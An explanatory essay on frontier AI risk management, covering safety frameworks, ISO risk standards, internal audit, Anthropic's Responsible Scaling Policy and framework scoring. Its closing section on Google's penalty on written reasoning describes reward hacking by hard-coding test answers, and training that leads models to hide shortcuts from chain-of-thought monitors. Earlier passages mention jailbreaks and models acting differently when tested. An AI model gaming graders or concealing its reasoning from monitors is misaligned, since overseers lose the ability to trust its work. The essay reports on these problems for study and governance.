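# Balancing engineering practice, regulation and risk management in frontier AI development

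## Engineering controls, risk management and regulation in a frontier AI company

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. Developing these models safely takes three kinds of work. Engineers build and test safeguards, which are technical or operational measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Examples include filters on users' requests, isolated test environments and activity monitors. Risk managers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and judge whether the company should accept the risk. Lawmakers and regulators set duties and penalties from outside the company.

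Engineering, risk management and regulation depend on each other. A regulator cannot enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure, and a risk manager's estimate is only as good as the engineers' tests behind it. Engineers can always add another safeguard, and they cannot decide from engineering alone when to stop.

### One model from training to monitoring

When a company trains a new model, its engineers choose the training data and can leave out dangerous material, such as information on chemical weapons. Later they fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples and feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. Filtering the data has the advantage that nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the research literature by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), reports early evidence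 that filtering works for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

At this stage, risk managers mainly decide which harms the company will look for and how much risk it will accept. They write these decisions into a safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. California already requires large developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply theirs to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). EU law uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while US state laws use "catastrophic risk" and define it by numbers of casualties or amount of damage.

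The company's engineers then run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, often with some safeguards switched off to show the worst case. Risk managers compare the results with the framework's capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test particular abilities at the company's request, and the EU code requires independent assessors under certain conditions. How much these outside testers can find depends on the access the company gives them. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which testers who saw only the model's outputs missed risks.

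Then the company's own staff start using the model, perhaps as an agent that writes code. This counts as internal use whether or not the company ever releases the model. Engineers restrict access and keep logs. Risk managers should decide who may use the model and for what, but some researchers cited by Ziosi and colleagues suspect that rules for such decisions may be largely absent. California's law requires frameworks to cover internal use, but outside checks mostly do not cover it, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The newest models therefore get the least scrutiny at the stage when they are often first used.

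A coding agent can also create hazards that testing one part at a time will miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems safety methods to a coding agent, because interactions between parts can be dangerous even when no single part has failed. For example, an agent might write sound code faster than its human reviewers can read it, so that unread code reaches the company's systems even though the agent and the review procedure both work.

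Before release, engineers add input and output filters and set up usage monitoring. Risk managers estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place, and compare it with the limit. Management then decides whether to release the model fully, release it gradually or with restrictions, or not release it. If the company goes ahead, it must explain why in a report on the model under the EU code.

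After release, engineers patch weaknesses, risk managers check predictions against events, and regulators receive reports. US state frontier AI laws use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report. Developers now layer safeguards across training, release and monitoring so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm, a strategy known as defence in depth. Even so, a 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes the report's 2026 edition as finding that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write some practices into law.

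### The risk management cycle and two definitions of risk

Risk management is a cycle, and its best-known general description is ISO 31000, the guidelines that the International Organization for Standardization published as *Risk management* (2018). Ziosi and colleagues divide the ISO 31000 process into five stages. A case from their review, in which criminals use a model to attack small businesses with ransomware, illustrates each one.

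1. *Planning.* The company decides that losses to small businesses count as harm and how much added loss is too much.
2. *Identification.* It traces how the harm could come about: attackers use the model to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages.
3. *Analysis.* It estimates how much more often such attacks would happen and succeed, and what they would cost.
4. *Evaluation.* It compares that estimate with the limit from the planning stage.
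5. *Mitigation.* If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, then repeats the analysis with the safeguards in place.

Communication, monitoring and record-keeping run alongside all five. ISO 31000 is only guidance. Auditors may use it as a benchmark, but ISO states that it cannot be used for certification, so a company can say it follows ISO 31000 without having passed any test.

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. This definition is sensible for running an organisation, but it counts both the chance that a rival launches first and the chance that a customer builds a weapon as risks. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51 and written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health,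 or damage to property or the environment, so it excludes missed revenue.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider the Guide 51 definition the better fit for AI because the harm may fall on society and not only on the developer. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the stages from ISO 31000 and most of the content from Guide 51.

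Guide 51 also defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who speaks for society. The guide ranks ways of reducing risk: first a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Design comes first because guards can fail and users can ignore instructions. Most safeguards that companies place around a finished model are guards in this sense.

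### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, without safeguards, a model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, though nearly all years would have none. Engineers build a safeguard that cuts the probability by 90%. The residual risk is 1% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1% per year, or an average of one death a year. This is half the company's limit of 0.2% per year for an event this severe, so the model passes.

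Now suppose the 1% was a guess, and that equally careful people could have said 0.1% or 10%.

| Starting probability per year | Residual probability | Against the 0.2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Five times over |
| 1% | 0.1% | Half the limit |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | A twentieth of the limit |

In the top row, the company must not release the model. In the bottom row, it did not need the safeguard, since 0.1% was already under the limit. The safeguard, severity and limit are the same in every row, so whether the company can release the model depends on whether the starting probability is above or below 2%. There is no record of past attacks from which to determine that probability.

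The 90% figure is also uncertain. Suppose it came from a test in which the safeguard stopped nine attempts in ten. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing every time. Against that attacker, the safeguard cuts the risk by roughly a third, and the residual probability in the middle row rises to about 0.65%, more than three times the limit. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how a safeguard that stops most single attempts can do badly against a persistent attacker.

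Other industries use explicit risk limits. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These two nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate as imprecise as the one in the table could put the same reactor above the upper limit or below the lower one.

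AI companies mostly avoid the problem by using capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A test can show whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but not how many people would try one, which targets they would choose, or how large the losses would be. Touzet and colleagues regard capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate rather than a complete estimate. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk itself with nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cybercrime, which break an attack into steps and estimate how much AI changes each one. For risks such as losing control of an AI system, there is no relevant history to calibrate estimates against.

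### Open problems at each stage

The review by Ziosi and colleagues lists 39 unresolved problems across the five stages and identifies who is best placed to work on each, but proposes no solutions. It sorts the problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a misfit with established risk management, and poor implementation of things already agreed. Nearly half are problems of misfit, the largest group, which suggests that the difficulty goes beyond companies being slow to adopt known methods.

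Poor implementation is evident in how companies decide whether to accept a risk. Some stop development or withhold a model if it crosses a capability threshold. Others apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Many leave out a safety margin, although the EU code calls for one to cover weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. An outsider who reads that two models are both "below threshold" learns very little about which is more dangerous, and fixing this requires no new science.

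Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, are an example of a method that fits frontier AI poorly. Several industries rely on them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun using them for some risks. But the method was developed for mature systems whose hazards engineers could list. It is less useful when hazards are numerous or ill-defined, and a well-made argument that omits an unforeseen hazard may leave a company overconfident. Adding risks together is hard for a similar reason. Established methods allow an increase in one risk if an equal reduction elsewhere offsets it, but it is unclear what that would mean for a model that is slightly better at helping to build weapons and slightly less discriminatory.

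Researchers do not agree on how to design capability evaluations that stay valid as models improve. The review lists this problem under analysis, and it lists no problems of scientific consensus in its parts on risk acceptance and deployment decisions. Yet of the consensus problems it lists, this one harms those decisions most, because a decision to release a model relies on evaluation results that can be misleading. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than real users will. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the score. A capable enough model may also behave differently when it is tested.

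Some companies judge marginal risk, the increase over a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. They then don't have to estimate absolute risk, but small increases can compound. If a hypothetical company accepts any model that is at most 20% riskier than the last, five releases in a row can pass while total risk rises to about two and a half times its original level.

### The three lines model

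Because these estimates are so uncertain, it matters who makes them and who is free to question them. The three lines model of corporate control, described by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is one way to divide this work. The first line is the people who own a risk because their work creates it, which in a frontier AI company would be the teams that train the model and run the products. The second line advises, monitors and challenges them, and would include a chief risk officer and the staff who maintain the safety framework. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board, makes no management decisions, and gives independent assurance about the other two. The IIA has included a revised version of the model in its *Statements of Position* since July 2026, and Mims (2026) finds in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure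 is unchanged.

In the invented safeguard example, the engineers report that the safeguard stops 90% of attempts. The risk officer asks what happens when an attacker tries ten times. Internal auditors ask whether anyone ran the test as described, whether the risk officer saw the failures, and whether the company waited for the answer before release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) says that the chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, while the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report.

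According to the IIA, the second line is never fully independent of management, regardless of reporting lines, because its advice feeds into management's decisions. A safety team that builds a filter and also judges whether it is good enough is even less independent, since it holds first-line and second-line roles at once. The IIA permits this combination of roles, which makes the third line more important.

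Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frontier AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older industries. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The study graded published commitments, so a company could have an auditor that its framework doesn't mention. It also found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Any release or incident raises the questions of who set the limit, who measured the risk, who made the final decision, who could veto it and who checked.

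Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model (whether its filters hold), of the systems around it (whether the logs and access controls work) and of governance (whether anyone can stop a release). Findings about the model cost the most to obtain and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing new techniques. Findings about governance cost the least and last longest. Most outside assurance today covers the model or the company's information security, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of any that covers whether a company follows its own safety framework. A compliance audit is an outside check on whether the company did what its framework or the law requires, but a company with a weak framework can pass one even if its model is dangerous.

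### Borrowing from nuclear power, aviation and finance

The three lines model comes from outside AI, and many researchers want to borrow much more from other industries. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else, and Touzet and colleagues partly credit rigorous risk modelling for the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on the habits of safety-critical industries, which use independent verification and study near-misses on the view that attention to process can prevent many catastrophes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars have studied the US nuclear and aviation regulators as templates, along with nuclear liability law, which often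 makes the operator liable, caps that liability and requires insurance.

Advocates disagree about which industry to copy. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, matches each feature of AI risk to a field that already deals with it: finance for speed, cybersecurity for adversaries, general corporate risk management for breadth, and environmental regulation for harm to outsiders. It leaves out nuclear power because reactor technology changes slowly.

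Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, gives the fullest reply. A nuclear risk assessment covers a short list of events that could damage the reactor core, and a drug trial measures effects chosen in advance, but a frontier model might do almost anything a human mind can do. When he wrote, there were no case studies or failure statistics for the worst risks. He argues that mature methods could take decades to develop, and he wants companies to publish rough commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

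Much of the reply is correct. Engineers do not design a model's inner workings part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to prove that a failure cannot happen. Touzet and colleagues concede that this rules out hard guarantees for now. Models also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three new models would come out between annual audits. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports and over-represent incidents that drew publicity.

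The remedy, revising commitments, is less convincing than the diagnosis because revisions can also weaken them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had done this without clear justification. Their scores also suggest that boards, auditors and vetoes carry over fairly well from older industries, but that failure rates do not. A company that copied the best practice found at any of the twelve companies would score 75% on governance and only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation.

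The Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but frontier AI companies still largely choose their own limits, as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

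## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company sets its own risk limits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This voluntary policy tied levels of model capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

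Anthropic's promise did not depend on other companies making the same one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided for itself what level of risk was acceptable and did not state it as a probability.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal, which seems right. In response, it extended the deadline to six months and dropped a numerical safety margin that its evaluations could not reliably establish. Both changes had technical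 reasons, but they also show how easily a company that sets its own limits can change them to match what it already does.

### One threshold and the safeguards it triggered

One of the policy's thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons. In the current wording, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

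In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for the safeguards this threshold would require, known as ASL-3. A dangerous request would have to get past four layers:

1. *Access controls.* Most users get the standard restrictions, and only vetted partners can have them adjusted.
2. *Real-time classifiers.* Separate models check the user's prompt, then score the answer while the main model is still writing it.
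3. *Later monitoring.* A cheap model scans conversations afterwards and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. *Rapid response.* If someone finds a jailbreak, meaning a way to trick the model past its restrictions, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers.

The plans also included measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. More than one person would have to authorise access to them, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

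Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring them, but acted as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause. In this case the policy worked as its designers intended, since engineers knew well in advance what they had to build and nobody had to settle the exact level of risk before acting.

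In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard for this reason or because the old one was hard to meet in time.

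In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to a blogger's commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for this category of risk, though to no higher than "low".

### What version 3 changed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

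Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy combined the two, while the new one lists them in separate columns of its main table. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations. This separation ended the unconditional promise to pause.

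For the weapons threshold described above, the two columns differ little, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ most for AI that automates research and development. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also limit the ability of its own staff, including the chief executive, to bypass the rules on using the model. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It intends to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically test the model's behaviour, strengthen its internal attempts to break the safeguards, and publish reports. Anthropic has openly stated what it thinks safety would require without promising to do it, which is a weaker commitment than the one it replaced.

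Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The work is useful and the deadline probably helped, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and assessed the result itself.

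A conditional form of the pause survives in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and it commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
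- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay as needed until it matches their overall level of protection.

If rivals are close behind and Anthropic cannot tell how safe they are, neither commitment applies. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in.

Four revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as the ability to replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)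 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

### Who decides, and what outsiders see

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out the risks from its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Version 3.4 of the policy divides the responsibilities as follows.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
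| Measuring the risk | Anthropic's own experts, with critical feedback from colleagues |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Checking | An outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year, and outside experts review some Risk Reports |
| Stopping the work | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in one case the board and the Trust |

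One staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and approves development and deployment decisions. The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must explicitly approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, measured against other developers' models. The board can always overrule or replace the chief executive, but the policy gives it no routine veto.

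Staff have more access than the public. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member.

The annual outside check only audits compliance. Outside review of the risk assessment itself is required only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator thezvi. Thezvi also finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core risks. The omission is odder because Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview that April over its hacking ability.

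Anthropic has nevertheless let METR review the parts of its reports on automated research, and METR has publicly disagreed with it. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. For the August edition, METR had access to a private version and other confidential data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it.

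### A threshold met in November 2026

The threshold in dispute is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. For the threshold to be met under version 3.4, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. The July revision narrowed the test. If AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it equally, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged, the threshold would not be met.

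Anthropic said in its August report that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference leaves the decision to the judgement of whoever applies it.

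On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing was about a trend rather than a single model. Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmarks. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the determination, and Zinner found no announcement of it outside the filing.

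Meeting the threshold activated Anthropic's own plan of security research, logging and testing, but did not oblige the company to pause. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Meeting the threshold may also have satisfied half of the first condition for a delay, if a highly capable model is now imminent. The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic decides whether it has that evidence.

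### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic justifies the end of the unconditional promise with an argument about collective action, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do, and not on any one of them.
2. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
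3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. Therefore, a careful developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

Other developers affect some risks more than others. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model, so one company's restraint achieves little if equally capable models are available elsewhere. Restraint does more to reduce the risk of loss of control. If a company's own model might sabotage its work, pausing removes that danger whatever competitors do, although the danger from their models remains.

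Some invented numbers show what the claim about the weakest developers requires. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4.9%. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 3.9%. For the pause to make the world less safe, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 1% to about 1.25%. If the developer that paused had been only half as risky as the others, which is the case Anthropic has in mind, a rise to about 1.12% would be enough. However, the old promise applied when a company's safeguards were not ready, and its own risk is likely to be unusually high then. If that risk were 2%, the others would have to reach about 1.5%.

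Nobody knows how much riskier competitors would become if one company paused alone. They might speed up to take its customers, or they might face more pressure from governments and staff to stop as well. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was reasonable to prepare for a likely problem, but Anthropic had no example of a lone pause going wrong.

The old policy also had an exception for this problem. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards only if another developer had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Under version 3, Anthropic can go ahead without showing that any competitor has acted irresponsibly.

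The claim that a company would lose the ability to do safety research if it paused depends on how long the pause lasts. During a pause of a few weeks, a company keeps its staff, its existing models and most of its income. A year-long pause would harm its research far more, because its researchers would be studying models several generations old. Anthropic can also absorb a delay more easily than it once could, because it raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). However, its shareholders may now be less patient with a delay.

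Anthropic's wider strategy is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lone pause would have no good influence on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. If competitors copy other safety practices, they might also copy a pause to some extent. Amodei would probably reply that copying a pause would require a much greater sacrifice, and that authoritarian states would not do it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wants legislation to slow it down. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

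The argument gives a good reason to make a pause depend on what competitors do, but it doesn't establish what a company should do when it cannot tell what they are doing, a situation Anthropic expects to be common. Version 3 lets development continue in that case. Anthropic's premises are also consistent with the opposite rule, under which it would delay unless it had strong evidence that delaying would make things worse.

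### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes three main charges: that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first"; that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public; and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

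Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Hendrycks directs the Center, so this is an organiser's account. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several leaders of groups that want to pause AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they also include the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, from the movement to accelerate AI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree about what it should do instead.

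Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause. It is less fair to say it did so "quietly", because Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 in a public post and logs every revision, though the word fits the November determination better. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, and Amodei concedes part of it. He says being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic by saying it has several times given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. The statement is only three sentences long and doesn't address the argument about pausing alone, so it will persuade few people who accept that argument.

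### How researchers score safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed with 33%. The comparison used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups, respectively.

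The researchers gave each framework one of seven scores, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary and in-depth. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One or two researchers did the first assessment, and two others reviewed every score. The process still involves judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

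Companies scored lowest on some of the most basic questions. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none expressed this as a probability combined with a severity. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company set a firm number for how well its filters had to work, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

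A separate criterion covered promises to halt development, and the best score on it was 50%. OpenAI promised to halt at its highest thresholds but did not address withdrawing models already in use. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, which exempts it when a rival's model is equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

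Company rankings depend on what the graders assess. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than frameworks. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, mainly because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments.

A score for a framework can show whether a company has made promises specific enough for others to check. It is weak evidence of how safely the company behaves, because companies may not keep their promises. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report such results. A company can also get credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high.

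Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2, not version 3. A new score could stay level or even rise, because the pause counts as only one criterion and version 3 added regular risk reports and outside review. During the period the 34% covers, Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers also had a gap that the company discovered later and that someone grading the policy document could not have found.

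## Google's penalty on written reasoning: a training change that weakened safety evidence

A company that sets its own risk limits needs to know what its models are doing, and some of its best evidence is the text a model writes while it works. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally made this text less informative in one training run. The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google measured how much less informative the text became.

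### Rewards, shortcuts and written reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic grader scores each attempt, adding points as a reward or subtracting them as a penalty. The training software then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The model gets better at whatever the grader scores, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. If the grader only checks that the program passes five tests, the model can get full marks by writing the five expected answers into the program, without fixing anything. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

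Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps them with harder problems, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety researchers. A model that is about to copy in the expected answers often writes that it plans to do so.

Developers can use a second model to look for such statements. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks and found that monitoring its reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o worked as the monitor even though it is weaker than o3-mini. This is encouraging because a company may have to use an older, trusted model to monitor a newer, untrusted one. *Chain of Thought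 Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, describes readable reasoning as a rare opportunity to check a model's intentions.

### What Google's percentages measure

Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts, and in this run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model could therefore lose points for writing about a shortcut. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They contain three measurements, each with a different base:

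- The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, relative to its level at the start of training.
- Features of the finished solutions that are associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, also relative to the start.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of all the hacks, not of all the solutions.

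To see what these figures would mean for a reviewer, suppose that 100 of 1,000 solutions initially contained a shortcut and that this number grew by 26%, as the telltale features did. Suppose also that the model never mentioned a shortcut it had not taken.

| Out of 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Contain one that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
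| Contain one that the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Have reasoning that mentions no shortcut | 911 | 920 |
| Share of those 920 or so that contain one anyway | 1.2% | 5.0% |

A reviewer who counted suspicious words would conclude that the problem had shrunk by 61%. One who read all the reasoning and counted the solutions where the model admitted a shortcut would find a drop of about 10%. Both would think the model was improving, although it was taking 26% more shortcuts. A reviewer who approved every solution with clean reasoning would let through about four times as many shortcuts as before.

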